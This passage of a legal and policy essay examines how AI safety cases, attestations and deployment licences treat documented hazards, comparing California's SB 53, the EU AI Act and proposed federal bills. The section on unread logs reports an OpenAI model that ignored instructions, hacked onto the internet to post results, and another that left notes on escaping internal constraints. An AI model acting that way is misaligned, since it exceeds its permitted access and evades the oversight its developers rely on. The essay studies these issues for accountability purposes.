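# Known hazards left out of AI safety cases and deployment licences: coverage, disclosure and burden of proof

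## AI safety cases, deployment licences and the facts they rely on

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a user make a biological weapon. The results go into documents that company boards, regulators, customers and insurers act on. Sometimes a document leaves out a danger even though the developer's own files already contain evidence of it. A *documented hazard* is a dangerous capability or failure that someone, at the developer or elsewhere, recorded in writing before the document took effect. The consequences of leaving one out depend first on the type of document, and AI developers now produce several types that are easy to confuse.

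### Safety cases, attestations and authorisations

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work for AI. The developer writes the case before a major decision, usually whether to release the system. An internal team or an outside reviewer checks it. The board or a regulator then relies on it to decide, and sometimes the regulator is also the reviewer. The case has to include an objective (how much risk is acceptable), arguments, evidence and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

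Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument" for current models, in which the system is acceptable because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and test results show that the model stays below them. In their illustration, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case, so a safety case can become outdated even if it left nothing out.

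An *attestation* is a signed or published statement by a developer or auditor that specific safety facts are true. Often nobody checks it before it appears. Its readers, who may be customers, investors, officials or the general public, trust it because the signer has something to lose if it proves false. An attestation need not argue, as a safety case must, that the facts show the system is safe. A safety case is also an attestation if a company officer signs it and vouches for its contents.

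An *authorisation* is a licence, permit or certificate that gives official permission to deploy a system. The developer writes the application, and a public authority grants the authorisation after its own staff or an outside assessor has checked the application as thoroughly as the law requires. The developer relies on the authorisation to operate, and the public relies on the authority to have made sure the application was checked. The *issue date* is the day the authority grants an authorisation or the signer signs an attestation.

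### Soundness, permission and liability

When an omitted hazard comes to light, people tend to combine three questions into one by asking whether the document is "still valid". The three questions have different answers, and different people have to answer them.

Engineers and reviewers decide whether the safety argument is still sound by looking at the evidence, regardless of who is to blame. A hazard that nobody could have found damages the argument as much as one that staff concealed.

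The authority that granted permission, or a court reviewing its decision, decides whether the developer may still deploy, based on the terms of the permission and the statute under which it was granted. Where the law did not require permission, the issue is whether any official has the power to stop a deployment already under way.

Courts decide whether an injured person or a public prosecutor can still hold a developer liable after it receives a permit. The permit may help the developer a great deal or not at all, depending on what protection the legislature attached to it. Such protection can be very specific. For example, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, shields the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself. This immunity does not cover the company behind the system, which would need a different legal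 basis for any protection.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States has no general federal licence for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Developers also have no broad federal duty of disclosure. In September, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that they have no general obligation to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. More general laws still apply in some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product.

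Federal agencies review some new models, but only on a voluntary basis, under an executive order that President Trump signed shortly before early June 2026, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Even without a licensing requirement, the government forced the American developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

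Binding duties come from the states, and California's came first. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the thresholds: the law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for "large" developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Its main requirements are these:

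- Large developers publish a yearly framework describing how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only in-house.
- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report before deploying a new model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the kinds of output it produces.
- Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours where there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.
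- Employers may not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks, and must provide anonymous channels for doing so.

The transparency report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The statute requires this only of large developers, and CNA also limits the duty to companies above the $500 million threshold, but the Forum's account applies it to all frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a separate rule forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

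Under the definitions above, an SB 53 report is an attestation. No official approves it, and the developer can publish it on the day of release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature left the audits out of SB 53. A bad test result does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. That category covers harm that has happened, tampering, loss of control and models that evade their developer's safeguards. The public therefore learns of a worrying laboratory test result mainly from the large developer's own summary, if at all.

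*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while public bodies verify it. The report also finds that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For omitted hazards, verification matters more than disclosure, because a reader who sees only the published summary cannot tell what the developer left out.

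New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, as Singer and colleagues note. Descriptions of New York's RAISE Act written in 2025 may refer to an earlier version of the bill, which would have prohibited deployment of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and an April 2026 note from Mondaq gave 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. Neither state licenses frontier models.

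European law formally requires more, but it doesn't require a licence either. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that is very nearly a safety case. It includes their reasons for judging the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

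Within AI, true deployment authorisations are found in the regulation of automated vehicles. In California, a manufacturer cannot offer driverless cars for public use without a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and carrying paying passengers requires a further permit from the Public Utilities Commission. The application rules have required an attestation from the manufacturer that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. The industry also already uses safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues point out. The comparison with frontier models is limited because a vehicle permit covers stated roads, speeds and weather, whereas a general-purpose model is usually released to many users for open-ended purposes. It is therefore much harder to say which hazards an application for such a model ought to have covered.

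### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and its referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into tiers. All developers above 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report at or before deployment, listing each assessment of catastrophic risk made under their framework and its results. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their framework, and the lead auditor would sign the findings. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion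 and at least $10 billion in spending, would also retain an independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the lead assessor would certify that the report is accurate and "does not omit any material information".

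The bill creates licences for assessors but not for models. A large developer would need a current registration to develop or deploy a frontier model lawfully, but the filing covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so a company could complete it truthfully without disclosing alarming test results. The assessor's reports follow the calendar rather than the release schedule, so a developer could apparently launch a new model between two reports. Two provisions reduce this risk. The assessor must file a supplement within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the government can order an extra assessment at any time.

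The same U.S. House of Representatives bill deals separately with whether safeguards are sound, whether a model may be deployed, and who is liable for losses. Assessors would judge the safeguards, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Assessors would be immune from suit over catastrophic losses unless someone dies or suffers serious physical injury and the claimant proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no comparable immunity for developers. According to the summary, a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at any hearing.

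Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic's representatives had been pitching a draft bill to lawmakers, and Reuters also reported the details. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the outline, which includes tests, publication of findings and independent evaluation. The bill differs from the rival proposal most on who can stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
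|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards | A federal judge in the District of Columbia, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damages |
| Source of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
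| Outside checkers | Assessors with a Commerce Department licence | Evaluators on a Commerce Department register |
| Warning of imminent risk | Within 72 hours of the assessor's determination | Within 72 hours of finishing the assessment |
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting | Overrides some state laws, California's among them |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The table supports his view on the power to halt, since Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Both proposals let a developer release a model until someone intervenes.

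Neither is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress sits in January, so her version will probably have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

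Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closest to a check before release. It proposes independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework is an outline without statutory text.

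### An invented example

Suppose these facts, all of them invented:

- **3 March.** In a developer's internal test, its model completes a simulated network intrusion in 4 of 20 runs. The result goes into the company's files.
- **1 May.** The developer signs a safety case claiming that the model cannot do this. It cites another test, with 0 successes in 10 runs, and leaves out the March result.
- **1 June.** A regulator grants a licence to deploy the model.
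- **1 September.** Harm follows from a network intrusion that the model carried out.

The March result is a documented hazard whether the issue date is the signature on 1 May or the licence on 1 June. The safety case is an inability argument of the kind Buhl and colleagues sketch. Its evidence is thin even on its own terms, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would still fail all ten attempts in about 11% of such tests. The licence is the least realistic part, because no American regulator issues one for a frontier model. The closest existing equivalent is the vehicle permit.

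Several facts are left unspecified because the legal outcome may depend on them. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or given it different tools. The person who ran the March test may have told the head of safety or told nobody. The licence application may have asked for every relevant test result or only for a summary.

The same events could happen in California today, without the licence. The developer would publish a transparency report and release the model. The March result would belong in the report's summary if a large developer had run the test as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under its framework, but the duty to summarise might not cover a test that an engineer ran out of curiosity, outside the framework. The FRONTIER Act's transparency report has the same gap, although an assessor who knew of the result and thought it material could not honestly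 sign the bill's certificate while leaving it out. An intrusion that costs one company a few million dollars also falls far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion that define catastrophic risk in both texts, so the March result might never have counted as evidence of such a risk, however directly it predicted what happened in September.

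## When a hazard counts as known

A developer can have a hazard documented in its files without knowing about it. In the invented example, the company may have signed the safety case before anyone in charge had opened the file with the March result. Duties to disclose a danger often depend on what the developer knew or should have known, and the law distinguishes more kinds of knowledge and ignorance than everyday speech does.

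### Awareness, avoidance and ignorance

*Actual knowledge* is awareness of the hazard by a person whose knowledge counts as the developer's. American judges have read the phrase literally. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), an Intel employee sued the managers of his retirement plans more than three years after receiving emails and online notices about the plans' investments. The managers argued that he had missed a three-year deadline, which ran from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the investments. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the notices. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of what is in documents he receives but does not read.

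The ruling interprets one word in a pension statute, and it protected an individual saver from being held to know what was in paperwork written by others. A court might have less sympathy for a developer, which writes and organises its own files. But wherever a statute used the word "actual", its ordinary meaning would still make it hard to argue that a developer knew of a hazard just because its files mentioned it.

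*Constructive knowledge* is knowledge the law attributes to a person who would have learned the fact by reasonable inquiry. If the March result was in a shared results folder and the team writing the safety case never looked there, the developer probably had constructive knowledge of it but may have had no actual knowledge of it.

*Wilful blindness* lies between the two. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, chose to copy a rival's deep fryer that was sold overseas and had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning it. A person who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified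 risk is reckless, and one who should have known of it but did not is negligent, but neither counts as knowing.

The lawyer's search has a close counterpart in AI testing. Suppose the head of safety hears that the model did alarmingly well in March with certain software tools. She then orders the May test from an outside evaluator, but withholds the tools and does not mention March. The result of 0 successes in 10 runs would be weak evidence of safety, because the evaluator did not have the tools that made the model dangerous. Pentalpha's legal opinion was weak evidence for the same kind of reason, since the lawyer was not told what Pentalpha had copied.

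English judges call the same thing "blind-eye" knowledge and seem to require a weaker belief. In *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)*, a 2001 House of Lords decision about an insured ship, Lord Clyde required at least a suspicion of a truth that the owner did not want to know and refused to investigate. Lord Scott likewise combined suspicion with a decision not to confirm it, and recalled Admiral Nelson raising a telescope to his blind eye. In *The Gloria*, an English shipping case of 1935, Mr Justice Branson thought that an owner could be responsible if he had reason to believe his ship was unfit and deliberately avoided an examination, but not if he only omitted precautions that would have revealed the problem. A developer that never thought of testing for network intrusion would not be treated as knowing about that hazard under either country's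 rules.

A developer that merely suspects a hazard, and has not tried to avoid finding out, does not know of the hazard. The suspicion itself can still be a fact that the developer knows. Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015*, a law-firm note on what British businesses must tell their insurers, points out that an allegation may be material whether or not it is true. By analogy, if an engineer emails the head of safety to say that the model could probably break into a network, the company knows that one of its engineers thinks so, even though it does not yet know that the model can.

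*Reasonable foreseeability* covers what a careful person in the developer's position would have anticipated, even if no evidence of it existed, whereas constructive knowledge requires a fact that somebody could have found. In January, there was no result from the March test to find, but a careful developer could already foresee that a model good at programming might be good at breaking into computers.

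### "Known and reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 13* governs the instructions that providers must give to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

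These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. The articles also don't apply to a general-purpose model as such. They would bind the developer in the invented example only if it supplied the model as part of a high-risk system, such as one that runs safety equipment on a power grid. No court has applied the articles yet, so what follows is an interpretation of their wording.

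Article 9 is better read as covering both known risks and reasonably foreseeable ones. On that reading, the provider has to analyse the March result even if nobody senior had heard of it, as long as a careful provider would have anticipated the risk. A provider might argue that a risk must be both known and reasonably foreseeable, so that a foreseeable risk is excluded if nobody at the company knew of it. But the second "the" in "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" suggests two groups. The provider's reading would also make "reasonably foreseeable" redundant, since anyone who knows of a risk can foresee it.

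Article 9 does not identify the person who has to know. That matters less than it might seem, because a risk that researchers have published is at least reasonably foreseeable to a provider that follows its own field. (EU product liability law has a separate defence based on the state of scientific knowledge.)

Article 9 is less clear about misuse. Breaking into networks would not be an intended use of the power-grid system, so the March result matters mainly as a risk of misuse. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the step that calls for countermeasures refers back only to risks that arise in the system's intended use. A provider could therefore claim that it need only record the misuse risk. Paragraph 5 makes that claim hard to defend, because it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified under all of paragraph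 2, including misuse.

Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying adequate technical information. This exclusion should rarely cover a hazard that the provider has already documented, because a provider can nearly always warn, and a warning is technical information. That applies even to the worst hazards, those with no technical fix, although a literal reading of the paragraph could excuse silence about them.

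Article 13 requires the instructions to cover "known and foreseeable circumstances" that affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks in intended use or foreseeable misuse. Neither phrase has "reasonably" before "foreseeable", although the drafters applied the word to misuse in the same sentence. The related recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also omits it. A strict reader would conclude that Article 13 reaches further than Article 9 and covers even far-fetched dangers. But Article 13 also requires the instructions to be concise, and listing every conceivable danger would make them too long.

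*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act using the principles of precaution and proportionality, and proposes adjusting its requirements to the severity and uncertainty of each risk. Under that approach, the instructions might need to include a remote chance of mass casualties but not an equally remote chance of a minor fault.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

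A company knows things only through people, so the law has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. American criminal law has a broad rule, under which courts may attribute to a corporation the knowledge of agents who act within their authority. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, from the University of Chicago Law Review, traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision. If the engineer ran the March test as part of her job, the rule would treat the company as knowing what she knew, even if she told nobody.

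The same article describes how managers could exploit an obvious gap by dividing the work so that no single employee ever knows enough. In the invented example, one engineer may know that the model succeeded in 4 of 20 runs while a colleague knows that the draft safety case claims the model can't do this, so neither knows that the claim is false.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) dealt with a similar gap. The bank had failed to report cash transactions above $10,000. An employee knew about the transactions but not the duty to report them, and others knew about the duty. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, and the jury convicted. On that approach, the developer knew on 1 May that its claim was false.

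A regulator could not rely on this "collective knowledge" doctrine, which appears only sporadically in the case law, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* makes the broader complaint that corporate law applies one doctrine of knowledge to every company, although knowledge works differently in companies of different sizes and industries. For example, if an AI developer has fifteen employees who share one channel for test results, their combined knowledge is close to what each of them knows, but in a company of several thousand it may be more than any one person could have held in mind.

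Britain's *Insurance Act 2015* offers the most complete statutory scheme of company knowledge that could serve as a model. A business that wants insurance must disclose every material circumstance that it "knows or ought to know". The insurer, like a licensing authority, has to decide on the basis of facts that the other side holds. The Act handles the two kinds of knowledge separately:

- A company *knows* only what its senior managers know, or what the people responsible for its insurance know. Their knowledge includes anything they suspected and deliberately refrained from confirming.
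- A company *ought to know* whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed, including information that outsiders hold.

An engineer who told nobody is probably not a senior manager, so under a licensing rule built this way the company would have no actual knowledge of the March result through her seniority. But according to the official explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, those "responsible for the insured's insurance" are expected to include an employee who helps to collect data for it, so her knowledge would count directly if she also supplied figures for the safety case. Otherwise, the result would count as known if a reasonable search would have revealed it. According to the notes, such a search is expected to cover people below senior management who hold relevant information, and almost any such search would include asking the testing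 team for its results.

The law firm CMS describes an English case in which the only person who knew about certain criminal charges was a man named Bairactaris, who exercised no independent judgment and merely carried out the owners' decisions. The court found that he was not senior management, and that the company therefore had no actual knowledge of the charges. A developer could exploit a rule like this by making sure bad results never got past junior staff. A legislature that adopts the narrow definition of knowing therefore also needs the duty to search.

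Suppose instead that an outside evaluator ran the March test. If the evaluator sent in a report, whoever read it at the company knew the result. If the report never arrived, the evaluator's knowledge may still count against the developer. The explanatory notes refer to the older idea of an "agent to know", someone with a duty to pass information to the company that engaged them, and an evaluator under contract to report its findings fits that description well. The *Insurance Act* makes an exception for confidential information that an agent acquired through unconnected business. On this approach, the developer would not be treated as knowing about a weakness that the evaluator discovered while testing a rival's model.

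A public paper is the weakest basis for showing actual knowledge, because someone at the company must have read it. Constructive knowledge is easier to argue if the paper is about the developer's own model than if it describes another company's model of similar ability. Publication can also excuse non-disclosure. Under the *Insurance Act*, unless the insurer asks, a business need not disclose what the insurer is presumed to know, such as what an insurer in that field would ordinarily know. If a licensing statute copied this exception, a developer could leave out a famous published attack and blame the regulator for not asking. The exception makes sense in insurance, where a careless insurer loses its own money, but it fits licensing poorly, because a regulator's carelessness would harm people who had no part in its exchange with the developer.

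### A log that no human read

AI systems now do much of the work inside AI companies. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that Anthropic's Claude models write over 80% of the company's internal code. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, could run the March test overnight and write "4 of 20 runs succeeded" in a log that no human opens before 1 May.

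No court appears to have decided whether a company knows what such a log contains. The closest authority on actual knowledge, *Sulyma*, favours the developer, because an unread document has not made anyone aware of its contents. The rules on attribution deal with the knowledge of people, and the *Insurance Act* refers expressly to "individuals", so they do not support a claimant's argument that the company knew because its AI agent did. As the law stands, the log is probably best understood as information that the company holds.

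A company that holds information may be expected to look at it. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act* require an underwriter to make a reasonable effort to search the insurer's electronic records, and it would be odd to expect less of a developer before it vouches for its model. What counts as a reasonable search depends on the log. A file labelled "network intrusion test" in the evaluation folder is much easier to find than a single line among millions of routine entries. But a developer that sells software able to read millions of lines will have trouble arguing that reading them was impractical. If it ran a competent automated search that missed the entry, it has a much better claim not to have known.

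The US Supreme Court left room in *Sulyma* for defendants to argue wilful blindness, and Shnitser's *Opinion analysis* adds that data on how people use electronic documents may help to prove actual knowledge. A server's access records could show that the head of safety opened the log on 4 March, though not that she took in its contents. An instruction that nobody should open the agents' logs until after the signing would be deliberate avoidance. Under the American test, a claimant would still need to show that whoever gave the instruction thought a bad result highly probable, whereas a suspicion might be enough under the English test.

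In the nearest real case, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. According to Transformer, OpenAI logged instances of misbehaviour and withdrew the model from internal use, but apparently did not disclose the incident publicly until at least ten weeks later. In the meantime it had publicised the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning the misbehaviour. Staff clearly knew about the misbehaviour, so the case raises questions about disclosure rather than about whether the company can be said to have known. Transformer also relays a Reuters report that is closer to the case of the unread log, in which an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Until a person finds such notes,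 the company holds written evidence of a hazard that none of its staff know about.

### How much detail the developer must know

A developer can know of a hazard in more or less detail, and how much detail the law requires can decide a case. Every developer knows that language models can help with hacking. If that general knowledge were enough, every hacking hazard would count as known, and one sentence of boilerplate would disclose them all. The law could instead require knowledge of the specific route to harm, such as which flaw the model would exploit at a particular company in September. Nobody knew this on 1 May, and hardly anybody ever will know such details in advance, so this standard would excuse almost every omission.

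A workable standard has to lie in between, requiring knowledge of the capability and the conditions under which it appeared. For the March result, that means knowing that the model completed a simulated intrusion in 4 of 20 runs with a particular set of tools and prompts. The shipping and patent cases are roughly consistent with this standard. In the *Star Sea*, the underwriters' argument concerned two particular defects, and a general awareness that ships can be unfit for sea would not have been enough. In *Global-Tech*, the Court refused to treat a "known risk" that a patent existed as knowledge of the patent. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to describe circumstances that *may* lead to risks, so a provider need not know how events will unfold.

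The hazard would still be known if the engineer had got her four successes only by writing elaborate prompts and connecting extra software, though its description should include those conditions. Even if ordinary users would never do this, someone planning an intrusion might well, and Article 13 explicitly covers foreseeable misuse. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tools, so it would be inconsistent to ignore prompting that already works.

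The developer has a better argument if the two tests used different versions of the model. Transformer notes that evaluators often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released product. If the March test used one, the developer knew what the model could do without guardrails, but not necessarily that the product it was about to release could do the same. That could fully rebut a charge of lying about the released product, but it's a poor defence if the safety case relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the ability altogether.

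### The incentive not to test

The choice between actual and constructive knowledge also affects what developers will try to find out. A simple calculation shows why. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

- A test costs 1 and finds a hazard with probability 0.2.
- If the test finds a hazard, disclosing it costs the developer 10 in delays and repairs, and averts the harm.
- A hazard that the developer does not disclose causes harm with probability 0.1, and the developer then owes 200 if the law treats the hazard as known.

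A developer that tests and discloses should expect to pay 1 for the test plus 0.2 × 10 = 2 for disclosure, or 3 in total. If it tests and hides what it finds, it should expect to pay 1 for the test plus 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4 in liability, or 5 in total. These totals are the same whether liability requires actual knowledge or only constructive knowledge, but the cost of not testing differs. A developer that doesn't test owes nothing if liability requires actual knowledge, and faces an expected liability of 4 if constructive knowledge is enough.

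| Developer's choice | Only actual knowledge creates liability | Constructive knowledge is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 0 | 4 |
| Test and disclose | 3 | 3 |
| Test and conceal | 5 | 5 |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, developers keep their costs lowest by not testing for hazards. Adding wilful blindness to the rule may not help much, because it requires a "high probability" of a hazard, and a 20% chance of finding one is hard to describe that way. The English test of suspicion plus a refusal to check might catch some developers who decide not to test, but those who never considered testing would be protected under *The Gloria*.

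If 200 is also the true loss to the victims, testing costs 3 and prevents an expected 4 of harm, whichever rule applies. Under the actual-knowledge rule, a developer that skips testing saves the 3 and the victims bear the expected loss of 4. Under a constructive-knowledge rule, the developer would bear that loss, so it has to weigh the 4 against the 3 that testing costs.

The result assumes that the developer cares only about expected cost, that disclosure always prevents the harm, and that the courts always trace the harm to the model and decide correctly. Relaxing these assumptions quickly weakens the incentive to test. Not testing becomes the cheaper choice again if the chance that a developer which did not test will have to pay falls below 75%, or if the developer can pay less than 150 before it goes bankrupt. If the chance of finding anything is below 10%, the test costs more than it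 saves, and a rational developer will skip it under either rule. Developers also test for reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as making a better product or satisfying large customers, so the actual-knowledge rule would not end testing altogether.

Organisations sometimes avoid learning bad news. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". This makes the incentive to avoid such knowledge plausible, but it isn't evidence that a different liability rule would have changed anyone's behaviour.

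The expected liability of 4 in the constructive-knowledge column also arises only if the law counts running the test as part of reasonable inquiry, and some constructive-knowledge rules do not. The *Insurance Act*, for example, attributes to a business what a search of *available information* would reveal. A test that nobody ran has produced no information, so a developer could search all its files, find nothing and satisfy the rule.

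American negligence law offers some support for going that far. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell below the required standard of care, even though tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost. Comparing the cost of testing with the harm it could prevent would also favour testing. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act directly requires providers to test before they put a system on the market, so a provider that skips the test breaks the law even if it didn't know about the hazard.

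The main objection to constructive knowledge is that it punishes honest ignorance. A small developer may have run every test its engineers could think of, and still face a judge who knows what went wrong and finds the missing test obvious. It also seems unfair to treat this developer like one that concealed the March result. The standard partly answers these objections by requiring *reasonable* inquiry, which can take account of a company's size and what testers knew how to do at the time, but this does not remove the problem of hindsight.

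Legislators could also attach lighter consequences to constructive knowledge than to actual knowledge. Similarly, under the *Insurance Act*, an insurer has a remedy even for an innocent failure to disclose if it would otherwise have acted differently, but the remedies differ when the failure was deliberate or reckless. A licensing statute could let the authority amend or suspend a permit whenever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the hazard, and reserve fines and prosecution for developers that knew of it or avoided finding out.

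A duty to search the files is also hardest on companies that keep good records. If the March engineer had written nothing down, the search would have found nothing and the developer would have been in a safer legal position. A rule based on constructive knowledge therefore needs a separate duty to run certain tests and keep the results. Without it, the rule will replace the incentive to avoid testing with an incentive to avoid keeping records.

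## False statements, half-truths and omissions

A developer that knows of a hazard can keep it out of a document in four ways:

- It can deny the hazard, which is a *false statement*.
- It can publish accurate facts that mislead because of what they leave out, which is a *half-truth*.
- It can stay silent although a rule requires it to report the hazard, which is a *breach of a duty to disclose*.
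- It can stay silent when no rule requires it to speak, which is *permitted silence*.

The developer's legal position is very different in each of the four cases, even when all of them leave the reader unaware of the hazard.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary ran terminals that stored products including a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had booked less storage, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking. Its share price then fell by about 41%.

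Moab, an investor, sued under an anti-fraud rule that forbids making false statements or leaving out facts needed to keep a statement from misleading. It argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind. The Court held unanimously that breaking the separate regulation was not enough, and that Moab had to identify a statement by Macquarie that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake, who makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

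The ruling did not make Macquarie's silence lawful, because the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce the disclosure regulation. The Court also pointed out that, in a different provision, Congress had made companies liable for leaving required facts out of share registration statements. The anti-fraud rule covers only dealings in securities, so a person harmed by an AI model could not use it. But the Court's method should also apply to AI statutes, since a court would again ask whether the legislature had banned only misleading statements or omissions as well.

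A company with no specific duty to disclose a hazard may still break the law by staying silent about it. In *International Harvester* (1984), the manufacturer knew that its tractors could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the tank, but it did not warn owners adequately. The Federal Trade Commission decided that this failure to warn was an unfair practice, though not a deceptive one. The Commission could try the same theory against an AI developer, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

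The developer in the invented example could leave out the March result in any of the four ways:

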